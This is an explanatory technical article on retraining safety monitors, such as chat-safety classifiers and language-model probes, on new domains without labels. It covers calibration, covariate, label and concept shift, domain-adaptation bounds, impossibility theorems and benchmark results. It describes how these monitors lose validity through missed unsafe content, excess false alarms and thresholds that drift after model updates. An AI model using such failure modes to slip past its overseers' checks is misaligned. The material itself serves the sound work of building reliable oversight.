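# Keeping safety monitors valid when they are retrained without labels on new domains

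## What a safety monitor is and how it is adapted without labels

A safety monitor is a model that scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of another system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers build monitors into self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones, where an alarm triggers a corrective action. Monitors are also common in chat applications, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on open AI and safety.

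The alarm should track the safety intent, which is a written policy or a defined event that people fixed in advance. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can check this with a laser sensor by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser detects. No sensor measures whether a chat message asks for help with fraud, so the owner writes a policy, people or other models label examples under it, and a classifier learns from the labels.

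When the inputs later change, the owner usually has many new inputs but few or no labels for them, and can adapt the monitor using only the unlabelled data. This often helps, but it can also produce a monitor that fits the new inputs well while its alarms no longer correspond to policy violations.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the company Reflection released for reviewing logged conversations between users and AI assistants. The classifier gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as cyber offence or chemical weapons. By default, it raises an alarm when any score reaches 0.5.

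A team with few reviewers may want a different threshold, so Ovalle and colleagues also tested the lowest one that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. It caught 78.6% of harmful requests. Its false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases flagged as unsafe) was therefore about 5%, and its miss rate (the share of unsafe cases passed as safe) was 21.4%. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but more misses.

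The share of alarms that are right depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are unsafe. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are unsafe. At the threshold above, the monitor catches 786 of the 1,000 unsafe requests and flags 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones, so about 14% of its alarms are right. With the same monitor and threshold, a base rate of 10% raises that share to 64%. A test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases therefore gives a much higher share than the monitor would achieve where unsafe cases are rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used such a balanced set to audit a commercial text-safety service, in a study commissioned by a software company. Of the alarms from the service's social-engineering detector, 95.7% were right. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound for that share would be 8.3% if only 1% of messages were harmful.

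Monitors that block live messages need much lower false-alarm rates than monitors that queue old logs for review. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that summarises how the large laboratories screen traffic, reports that Anthropic's current system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month on one model. That system screens everything with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and then runs a heavier check on only what the probe flags.

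AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose two unsafe messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe message scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 then raises no alarms.

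Owners may also want to read a score as a probability. A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of whichever answer the model gave, safe or unsafe), take the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. For 1,000 invented predictions:

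| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error is 0.06, or 6%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured nine chat-safety classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average error on user prompts was 14.4%, and several of the models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Newer models can do better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for its own classifier, and 1.5% after rescaling the scores with a single fitted constant, the temperature. It also tested a classifier that reasons in text before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of that classifier's scores were at 0 or 1, so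 moving the threshold between them would change almost none of its verdicts.

A monitor can rank inputs well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared classifiers and found that some of the strongest had less reliable probabilities. Conversely, if 99% of traffic is safe, a model that assigns every input a 99% probability of being safe has zero calibration error but catches no unsafe inputs.

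### What can change in the traffic

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs and labels together. The monitor was trained on labeled data from the source domain and must now work in the target domain. Suppose the chat classifier was trained on adults' conversations with a general assistant, and its owner now uses it to monitor a homework helper for teenagers. We write p for the source distribution, q for the target distribution, x for a message and y for its correct label.

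Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution alone, where p(x) and q(x) differ but p(y | x) = q(y | x). The teenagers use different slang and ask more chemistry questions, but any given message is as safe or unsafe as it was before.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is. Here p(y) and q(y) differ, while p(x | y) = q(x | y), so unsafe messages look the same as before but there are more or fewer of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses an example in which the base rate of unsafe messages rises from 20% to 35%. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold do not change, because each depends on only one class, but the monitor's probabilities become wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is unsafe should be multiplied by (0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.20/0.80), about 2.15, so a message that correctly scored 0.50 before the shift should now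 score 0.68.

Concept shift is a change in which inputs count as unsafe, so p(y | x) and q(y | x) differ. For example, the owner may decide that tips on extreme dieting or placing bets break the policy for teenagers. The messages could stay the same word for word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists updated safety criteria among the routine causes of shift, along with new spam patterns.

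Papers use different names for these shifts. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, call label shift "prior shift", and Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call concept shift "semantic shift" and mostly mean new classes. A bigger practical problem is that real changes mix all three shifts, and Kouw and Loog point out that nobody can verify the equalities above when the underlying distributions are unknown. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) states that only labels can confirm a change in p(y | x).

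### Why the labels are missing

Labelling by hand is expensive. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs cite an estimate that labelling 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily tweets for hate speech would take 350 workers and $50,000 every day. Language models have since made labelling far cheaper, and Ovalle and colleagues used a jury of them to label 60,361 training records. But the jury matched the majority of three human annotators on only 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

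Labels also arrive late. Banks may learn of a fraudulent card payment months afterwards. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a chat classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels come in, and that periodic offline checks may take days or weeks to find the drop.

Measuring the miss rate takes many labels because unsafe cases are rare. At a base rate of 1%, finding about 100 unsafe messages means labelling 10,000 random ones. Labelling only the messages that raise an alarm takes far fewer labels, but it gives no information about misses. Two-stage systems have the same gap by design, since the second stage never processes the messages that the first stage let through.

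Finally, real conversations are private, especially children's. Tuzhykov's audit used 2,332 synthetic cases, which its sponsor valued partly because they expose no real child's data. But the results suggest that the main set of cases was too easy. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Anthropic's Claude and 67.9% of those written by Qwen, a model family that Tuzhykov had kept out of the main set. The second figure is rough because the Qwen sample had only 28 harmful cases.

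### Four ways to adapt without them

The oldest approach is to reweight the source data. Each labelled source message gets the weight q(x)/p(x), which is larger for messages more typical of the target, and the owner retrains on the weighted examples. Under covariate shift, the weighted source error equals the target error on average, because the p(y | x) terms cancel. Under label shift, each class gets a weight, which the owner can estimate from the monitor's own alarms. If the monitor flags 80% of unsafe and 5% of safe messages in source tests, and 12.5% of all target messages, then the target base rate is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. Reweighting still minimises error on source labels, but gives more weight to examples that resemble the target. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested the limits of reweighting on a system that may decline to answer. After a label shift, exact reweighting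 raised precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, from 0.753 to 0.935, although the system then answered fewer than half of the cases. When only the labels' meaning changed, the ratio of input densities contained no information that could correct for the change.

A second family of methods changes the features, the internal numbers a network computes from each input, until source and target look alike. The statistical version matches summary quantities. For example, CORAL, described in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), matches the features' covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives the training objective for CORAL's deep-network form as the error on source labels plus a constant times the squared gap between the two matrices.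 In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) replaced the fixed statistic with a second classifier that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. During training, a "gradient reversal" step changes the features to make that classifier worse, while the main classifier keeps fitting the source labels. The most important caveat for a monitor comes from Kouw and Loog, who note that matching the inputs does not imply matching their labels.

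In self-training, the monitor labels the target data itself and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were true. Training therefore optimises agreement with the monitor's own earlier predictions. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) warns that a large share of pseudo-labels may be unreliable. The errors can also be uneven across classes. In an experiment in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021), four classes became rare among the pseudo-labels after the inputs shifted, which is especially worrying if the class of interest was already rare. Further training can then make the model more confident in its wrong predictions, which *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls confirmation bias.

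The last family, entropy minimisation, adapts a deployed model at test time, using the unlabelled inputs it receives and no source data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, also called Tent, that adjusts under 1% of a network's parameters to make its predictions on each batch more confident, meaning lower in entropy. The rationale is that confident predictions are more often correct. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the best simple baseline. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Some later variants, reviewed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), update only on inputs where the model is already fairly sure. The risk for the chat classifier is that an unsafe message wrongly scored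 0.3, on the "safe" side, will move closer to 0 as the classifier becomes more confident.

None of these four methods takes the safety intent as an input. The policy affects the monitor only through the source labels, and all later training signal comes from unlabelled messages or the model's own output. Suppose two owners have the same source labels and the same teenage users, but one bans betting tips and the other allows them. With the same settings and random seed, each method gives both owners the same monitor. That monitor must be wrong about betting tips for one of them, and the unlabelled data can't be used to tell which.

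### Three ways a monitor stops being valid

The most obvious failure is bad ranking, where unsafe cases no longer score above safe ones and changing the threshold can't help. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a camera-based safety predictor under four disturbances. AUROC averaged 0.944 in normal conditions, 0.774 with blurred images and 0.676 in the dark. For predictions 50 steps ahead in the dark, it was 0.547, which is close to guessing.

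A monitor can also keep ranking prompts well while its threshold or probabilities become wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the underlying language model. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, so tracking AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate without new labels. A threshold can also be badly placed without any shift. In Tuzhykov's audit, the risk score for gambling harm separated the English cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the service's decision rule still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

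A monitor can also rank items well and have a sensible threshold but use the wrong definition of unsafe. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare the labels in ten public benchmark sets with the researchers' own policy. Both models judged that the label conflicted with the policy for about 16% of items. If the models were right, a classifier that was meant to enforce that policy but reproduced the public labels would score 100% on the benchmarks and be wrong on about one in six items.

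A wrong definition of what a monitor should flag is often close to the right one. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes that kept their old thresholds blocked most of the harmless requests chosen to match harmful ones, which is at least consistent with the probes tracking topic more than harm. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about monitors that flag unusual inputs, since many unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Sometimes the right definition is up to the monitor's owner. Tuzhykov counts a bystander's report of ongoing abuse as a message that should raise an alarm, and the service caught 63.6% of such reports, compared with 95.1% of messages from perpetrators. A platform that wanted alarms only for perpetrators' messages would count many of those misses as correct.

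## Why matching two domains can leave a monitor wrong

Feature matching is based on a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which bounds a classifier's error on the target domain by a sum of three terms. The monitor's owner can estimate two of them without target labels, and feature matching tries to make both small. The third depends on the target labels, and matching can make it larger.

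### The bound and the term nobody can measure

Let h be a classifier from a class H, for example all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. Write e_S(h) for the share of source cases that h gets wrong and e_T(h) for the same share in the target. Then, for every h in H,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d compares the unlabelled inputs of the two domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the smallest e_S + e_T that any single classifier in H can reach.

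The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree. Moving from target to source changes that rate by at most ½d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because e_S(h*) + e_T(h*) is λ.

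Training a classifier to tell source inputs (labeled 0) from target inputs (labeled 1) gives an estimate of d. With equal numbers of each, ½d = 1 − 2r, where r is the error rate of the best such classifier. If the classifier does no better than chance, ½d is 0. If its error rate is 10%, ½d is 0.8 and the bound is nearly useless. The gradient-reversal training of Ganin and colleagues directly reduces d by changing the features until the domain classifier fails.

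Finite samples add a margin of 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to the bound, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is, m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, and 1 − δ is the confidence. For linear classifiers on 768 features, v is 769. With ten million messages from each domain, the margin is about 0.20 at 95% confidence, far too wide for a monitor when unsafe cases make up 1% of traffic. The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than as a guarantee for any particular monitor.

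Nobody can compute λ without target labels, because it includes the error of h* on the target. Most later bounds have the same problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of published bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

Matching the domains can increase λ. Suppose 3% of the source messages are sports questions, all safe. The teenagers' messages are the same except that betting tips, all unsafe, replace the sports questions. A flexible enough class of classifiers can tell the two topics apart, so ½d is 0.03, and λ is 0 because one classifier could flag betting tips and pass sports questions. Now the owner trains the features until the domains match, and the network does this by giving betting tips the same features as sports questions. The divergence drops to 0, but any classifier on the new features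 must treat the two topics alike and get one of them wrong, so λ rises to 0.03. The total is unchanged, but the possible error is now in λ, which the owner can't estimate, rather than in ½d, which the owner can.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can reliably do well when λ or d is large. The bound alone does not show this, because it is only an upper limit. The paper considers every learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and examines three assumptions: the unlabelled inputs are similar (small d), a good joint classifier exists (small λ), and covariate shift holds, so that each input has the same label in both domains.

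Small d and small λ together are enough for low target error, even if the learner ignores the target data and just minimises source error. Covariate shift plus small d is not enough, and neither is covariate shift plus small λ. In each case, there are source and target distributions where, for any learner and any amount of data, some labelling satisfies both assumptions but gives the learner at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the target.

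The construction for small d uses evenly spaced, numbered points on a line. The source contains only the odd points, which are all safe, and the target contains only the even points. Any interval on the line contains almost the same share of the source as of the target, and packing the points more closely makes the difference as small as you like. But no target point appears in the source, so covariate shift places no constraint on the target labels. The even points could all be safe or all unsafe, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it outputs, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

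Real inputs that lie close together usually have similar labels, but covariate shift does not include that assumption. It assumes only that the same input has the same label in both domains. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, the space of possible inputs is usually so much larger than the samples that the same point is unlikely to turn up in both. This is also true of most chat messages, so the assumption has no direct bearing on the labels of new ones.

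They also found a pair of cases in which reweighting the source data either corrects a classifier or makes it fail. Suppose each message has one number between 0 and 1, and monitors pass everything below a threshold and flag everything above it. Source messages are spread evenly over that range. They are safe up to 0.7, unsafe from 0.7 to 0.9, and safe again above 0.9. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which wrongly flags the top tenth of messages. The target messages all lie above 0.9.

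If messages above 0.9 are still safe in the target, the source-trained monitor is wrong about all of them. Reweighting fixes this by giving all the weight to source examples above 0.9, which are safe, so the retrained monitor passes everything. But if messages above 0.9 are unsafe in the target, the source-trained monitor was right about them by luck, and reweighting makes it wrongly pass them all. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in the two cases. The second case violates covariate shift, but the odd-and-even construction can fix that, and this is how Ben-David and colleagues prove the theorem for small λ.

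### A perfect match with every target case wrong

Feature matching can fail just as badly, even when a perfect joint classifier exists before matching. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which each input is again a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are unsafe. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are unsafe. (In the paper, the classes are 0 and 1 rather than safe and unsafe.) The rule "unsafe between −½ and 1½" classifies every input in both domains correctly, so λ is 0.

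The feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so the match is perfect. A monitor that raises an alarm above ½ makes no errors on the source. Four cases show what it does:

| Domain | Input | Correct label | Feature | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | −0.8 | Safe | 0.2 | No alarm |
| Source | −0.3 | Unsafe | 0.7 | Alarm |
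| Target | 1.2 | Unsafe | 0.2 | No alarm |
| Target | 1.7 | Safe | 0.7 | Alarm |

The monitor misses every unsafe target case and flags every safe one. No other classifier on these features does better overall, because any answer at a given feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The source and target error rates therefore always add up to 1, so λ has risen from 0 to 1 even though e_S and d are both 0. Matching also broke the covariate shift assumption. Before matching, one rule correctly labeled every raw input, but now a feature value of 0.7 corresponds to an unsafe case in the source and a safe one in the target.

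Subtracting each target input from 2 instead would have worked. This map turns 1.2 into 0.8 and 1.7 into 0.3. The domains again match perfectly and the monitor makes no source errors, but now it is also right about every target case. An owner without target labels can't tell from these results which map is right, because both give zero source error, zero divergence, and alarms on half of the target inputs, which is the true base rate.

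### When the base rate changes

In that example half of the cases were unsafe in both domains. If the base rates differ, perfect matching guarantees errors whichever map the network learns. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for this:

e_S + e_T ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the distance between the two domains' label distributions, and D_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the base rates differ but the feature distributions match, D_Z is 0 and the right-hand side of the bound is positive. Reducing the source error then raises the minimum target error the bound allows.

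If 1% of source messages and 20% of target messages are unsafe, a monitor with zero source error flags exactly 1% of source messages. Its alarms depend only on its features, so if those features are fully matched, meaning they have the same distribution in both domains, it also flags 1% of target messages. Out of 100,000 target messages, 20,000 are unsafe and the monitor flags 1,000. It misses 95% of the unsafe messages even if every alarm is correct, and more if any are false.

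The general formula gives a weaker lower bound than counting alarms directly. For base rates of 1% and 20%, the formula gives a minimum combined error of 4.2%, while counting alarms gives 19%. For the one-dimensional counterexample, the formula gives a minimum of 0 although the true combined error is 1, a gap that Zhao and colleagues note.

Moving the threshold doesn't remove the conflict. Lowering it raises the alarm rate by the same amount in both domains, so a monitor that flags 20% of the target also flags 20% of the source, where only 1% is unsafe. That may be acceptable if the source no longer matters, but the only labels available for choosing the threshold come from the source, and the old threshold fits them better.

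Matching can also make a monitor raise too many alarms. This may be the more common error for chat monitors, because developers often train them on sets with many unsafe examples. Suppose half of the source messages are unsafe but only 1% of the target messages are. If the domains are fully matched and the monitor makes no errors on the source, it will flag half of all target messages. Out of 100,000 target messages, it will flag 50,000, and at most 1,000 of those alarms (2%) can be correct.

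Partial matching loosens the limit. As long as H includes a classifier that never raises an alarm, the monitor's alarm rates in the two domains can differ by at most ½d. If ½d is 0.05 in the first example, the monitor flags at most 6% of the target and catches at most 30% of the unsafe cases. The limit tightens as the owner trains the monitor to bring d closer to zero.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in real networks. They used Ganin and colleagues' adversarial method to move digit classifiers between three datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits are not equally common. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, within ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. An owner with target labels would have stopped training at the peak. The decline fits the lower bound, though other kinds of overtraining could also contribute.

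In *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, Kharuk (2026) isolates the base-rate effect more cleanly. Kharuk simulated nine detectors recording showers of particles from cosmic rays, and trained a small network to estimate the energy of each shower. The detector response and the physics could differ between the labelled source and the unlabelled target. Adversarial matching handled these differences well as long as energies had the same distribution in both domains. When the energy distributions differed, matching pulled the distribution of predicted energies towards that of the source. Kharuk's remedy is to weight the source events during matching so that their energy distribution follows the network's current estimate for the target.

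The remedy also applies to safety monitors, although this is a toy benchmark where the task is to predict a number instead of a safety label. A monitor's owner could estimate the target base rate from the monitor's own alarms, as in the example with 12.5% of messages flagged, and weight the source classes to agree with it before matching features. The estimate is right only if the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

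### Two owners with the same traffic

The impossibility proofs use two labellings that cannot be told apart using unlabelled data. For a safety monitor, those can be the policies of the two owners from before, only one of whom bans betting tips. Suppose 1% of messages break both policies and another 3% are betting tips. If the adapted monitor ignores the tips and is right about everything else, it misses three quarters of what the stricter owner counts as unsafe. If it flags them, three quarters of the other owner's alarms are false.

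No method can satisfy both owners. By the same reasoning as in the proof of the bound, the monitor's error rates under the two policies must add up to at least the share of traffic on which the policies disagree, so at least one owner faces an error rate of at least half that share. Real disagreements can be large. If the language models in Ovalle and colleagues' comparison were right that about 16% of public benchmark labels conflict with the researchers' policy, any monitor must be wrong on at least 8% of the benchmark items when judged by either the labels or the policy, whichever gives the higher error rate.

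The theory excludes this problem by assumption. Ben-David and colleagues say that adapting a spam filter to a new user should work, assuming users mostly agree about what is spam. Redko and colleagues define domain adaptation as the case in which the inputs change and the task stays the same. They classify switching a filter from catching spam to catching hoaxes as a different category of transfer learning.

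An owner who has just banned betting tips wrote the new policy, so they don't need to infer it from traffic. They know that the old labels are out of date, and can relabel the source data or use a monitor that takes the written policy as an input. Adaptation on unlabelled traffic can't be relied on to pick up the change by itself.

The objection is weaker when the policy's wording stays the same but the messages are new. A policy may ban encouraging disordered eating, and teenagers may use coded phrases for it that never appeared in the source domain. A monitor that flags these phrases and one that passes them can give the same answers on all the labelled source messages. Nobody can tell from the policy which monitor is right without knowing what the phrases mean. Someone who understands the slang could settle this with a few labels, but more unlabelled traffic only shows how common the phrases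 are and which words appear near them. Those words may be a useful hint, but relying on them means assuming that messages in similar contexts have similar labels.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The usual reply to all of this is that real domains have structure, and with enough of it adaptation can work. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares the situation to causal inference, where success also tends to depend on assumptions about things nobody observes. For each assumption, an owner can check some parts from unlabelled inputs, and the rest takes labels:

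| Assumption | What unlabelled inputs can show | What takes labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift with overlap | Whether source examples cover the target inputs | Whether the same input still has the same label |
| Label shift | Whether the target could be a mixture of the two source classes | Whether each class really looks as it did before |
| Gradual change | Whether each batch of inputs resembles the one before | Whether the labels stayed the same between batches |
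| Clustered classes | Whether the inputs form separate clusters | Whether the gaps between clusters follow the policy |

Covariate shift with overlap means that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, with the same labels. With enough source data, an owner can then learn the right answer for every kind of target input, but how much is enough depends on the overlap. Suppose a kind of message makes up 10% of the target and 0.001% of the source. A set of 60,000 labelled source messages would contain, on average, fewer than one of them. If one did appear, reweighting would multiply its weight by 10,000, and a single label would decide how the monitor treats a tenth of its traffic. Ben-David and colleagues make the same point in theory, since their constructions still work when points missing from the source are given a very small probability there. Overlap in the raw inputs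 also doesn't protect against a bad feature map. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* warns that learned features may predict better in the source than in the target even when the adaptation problem has a consistent solution.

Under label shift, the proportion of unsafe messages changes, but unsafe and safe messages each look the same as before. A monitor that flagged 80% of unsafe and 5% of safe source messages must then flag between 5% and 80% of target messages. An alarm rate of 2% would show that something else has changed. A rate of 12.5% is consistent with label shift but doesn't confirm it, because new kinds of safe message that trigger the monitor could produce the same rate.

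Gradual change helps because a monitor that is nearly right about this month's inputs can label next month's for its own retraining, which is the idea behind gradual self-training. The owner can measure how much the inputs change each month, but can't tell from unlabelled data whether the meaning of the labels is also drifting slightly.

If safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, a monitor could place its boundary in the gap between them, where few inputs lie, and make few mistakes. An owner can check that the gap is nearly empty. But chat messages may well cluster by topic, with safe and unsafe chemistry questions in one cluster and safe and unsafe money questions in another. A boundary in the gap would then separate the two topics and leave safe and unsafe questions mixed on each side.

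Some assumptions make up for a gap in the source data. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a source in which one combination of label and background never occurs. In its example, bird photographs show landbirds on both land and water, but waterbirds only on land. A chat monitor would have the same gap if its source data had safe messages from adults and teenagers but unsafe messages only from adults.

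Ying and colleagues assume that each combination of label and background looks the same in both domains and only the proportions change. Under that assumption, they derive correct predictions for the target, including the missing group, and estimate the unknown proportions by matching distributions. They report better accuracy than methods that ignore the gap. They also describe how adversarial matching can fail here by aligning the missing group with a group that does exist in the source, as happened with betting tips and sports questions above. However, their method requires the background of every target message, and it still relies on the untested assumption that the groups haven't changed.

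*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) says that most of these assumptions are untestable in practice, and that few papers test them even in controlled settings where the labels exist.

The other solution is to collect target labels, and the theory gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training on a weighted mixture of source and target labels. Their bound is lowest with target labels alone once there are more than v/A² of them, where v is the VC dimension from before and A is the sum of ½d, λ and the sampling margin. For the linear classifier on 768 features, with A equal to 0.3, that is about 8,500 labels. The exact figure means little because A includes λ, but the less the two domains have in common, the fewer target labels it takes to outperform any amount of source data.

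### What the benchmarks found

None of this shows how often adaptation goes wrong in practice. The largest early test on realistic shifts came from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in real use, such as different hospitals or different years of satellite images. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and ran over 600 experiments. The table gives target scores for five of the eight, with higher numbers being better:

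| Task and score | Source labels only | CORAL | Adversarial | Pseudo-labels | Best method using unlabelled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours in tissue slides, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 27.5 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile user | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
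| Toxic comments, worst group | 66.6 | not run | not run | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Sagawa and colleagues ran the two matching methods, CORAL and adversarial training, on six datasets. Both scored below plain source training on all six, although some of the gaps are within the noise. Poor code is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the same implementations, apart from CORAL, beat source training on a standard benchmark that moves from photographs to sketches.

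On the tumour task, pseudo-labels raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals from 90.6% to 91.3% but lowered it on the new hospital by 14 points. An owner who checked only source accuracy would have approved the change. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the standard deviation between training runs on this task was 7 or 8 points for both methods. The best result came from SwAV, which learns general image features from the unlabelled slides before training on the source labels. It doesn't force the domains to match or use the classifier's own guesses as labels.

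The toxic-comment task is the closest of the eight to a chat monitor. A classifier labels online comments as toxic or not, and its score is its accuracy on the worst of 16 groups of comments, based on the demographic identities they mention. Sagawa and colleagues added 1.55 million unlabelled comments to 448,000 labelled ones. Pseudo-labels gave 66.9%, compared with 66.6% without the extra data, and further language-model pre-training on the new comments gave 65.7%. The differences between the three scores are within the noise.

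This is weak evidence about adapting to a target domain. The dataset has no unlabelled comments from the target domains, so Sagawa and colleagues had to use comments from other domains, and no method could adapt to the target directly. There was also little to gain, since training on the true labels of the extra comments only raised the score to 69.4%. The result does show that a classifier can be around 90% accurate on familiar data and still misclassify about a third of the comments in some group, and that adding a million and a half unlabelled comments did not change that.

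These classifiers are old, and a modern language model would probably score higher on most of the tasks. But later evidence suggests that adaptation adds less to a stronger model. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker), a controlled study of image classifiers, found that adaptation methods help less as the underlying networks improve. Its supplement reports that accuracy levels off after about 20% of the unlabelled target data. Collecting more source labels helped more than collecting more unlabelled target inputs, even though the labels came from a different domain. Closer alignment has also failed to improve probes moved between language models.

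### Choosing settings without labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as how strongly to match the features and when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues' digit classifiers show how much the stopping point matters. A researcher with a benchmark can try many settings and keep the one with the best target accuracy. The owner of a real monitor would do better to train on target labels if there were any. Without them, the owner has to rely on a validator, a rule that estimates target accuracy without target labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) calls the researcher's method an "oracle validator" and points out that it is unavailable in the situation these methods are for.

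Accuracy falls considerably without the oracle. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared many algorithms with and without it. With the oracle, the algorithms differed less than earlier papers had reported. The best validators of the time did not correlate well with true accuracy, and relying on them lost far more accuracy than separated the algorithms. An owner who has to choose settings without labels may therefore miss much of the gain that a paper reports for a new method. The WILDS results are also somewhat optimistic, because Sagawa and colleagues chose settings with labelled validation data from outside the source distribution.

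Later work improved on this without solving it. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) found some validators that work reasonably well for choosing settings. But existing validators could not reliably prevent outright failure in methods that adapt without source data or at test time. It calls this risk a likely "fatal blocker" for deployment.

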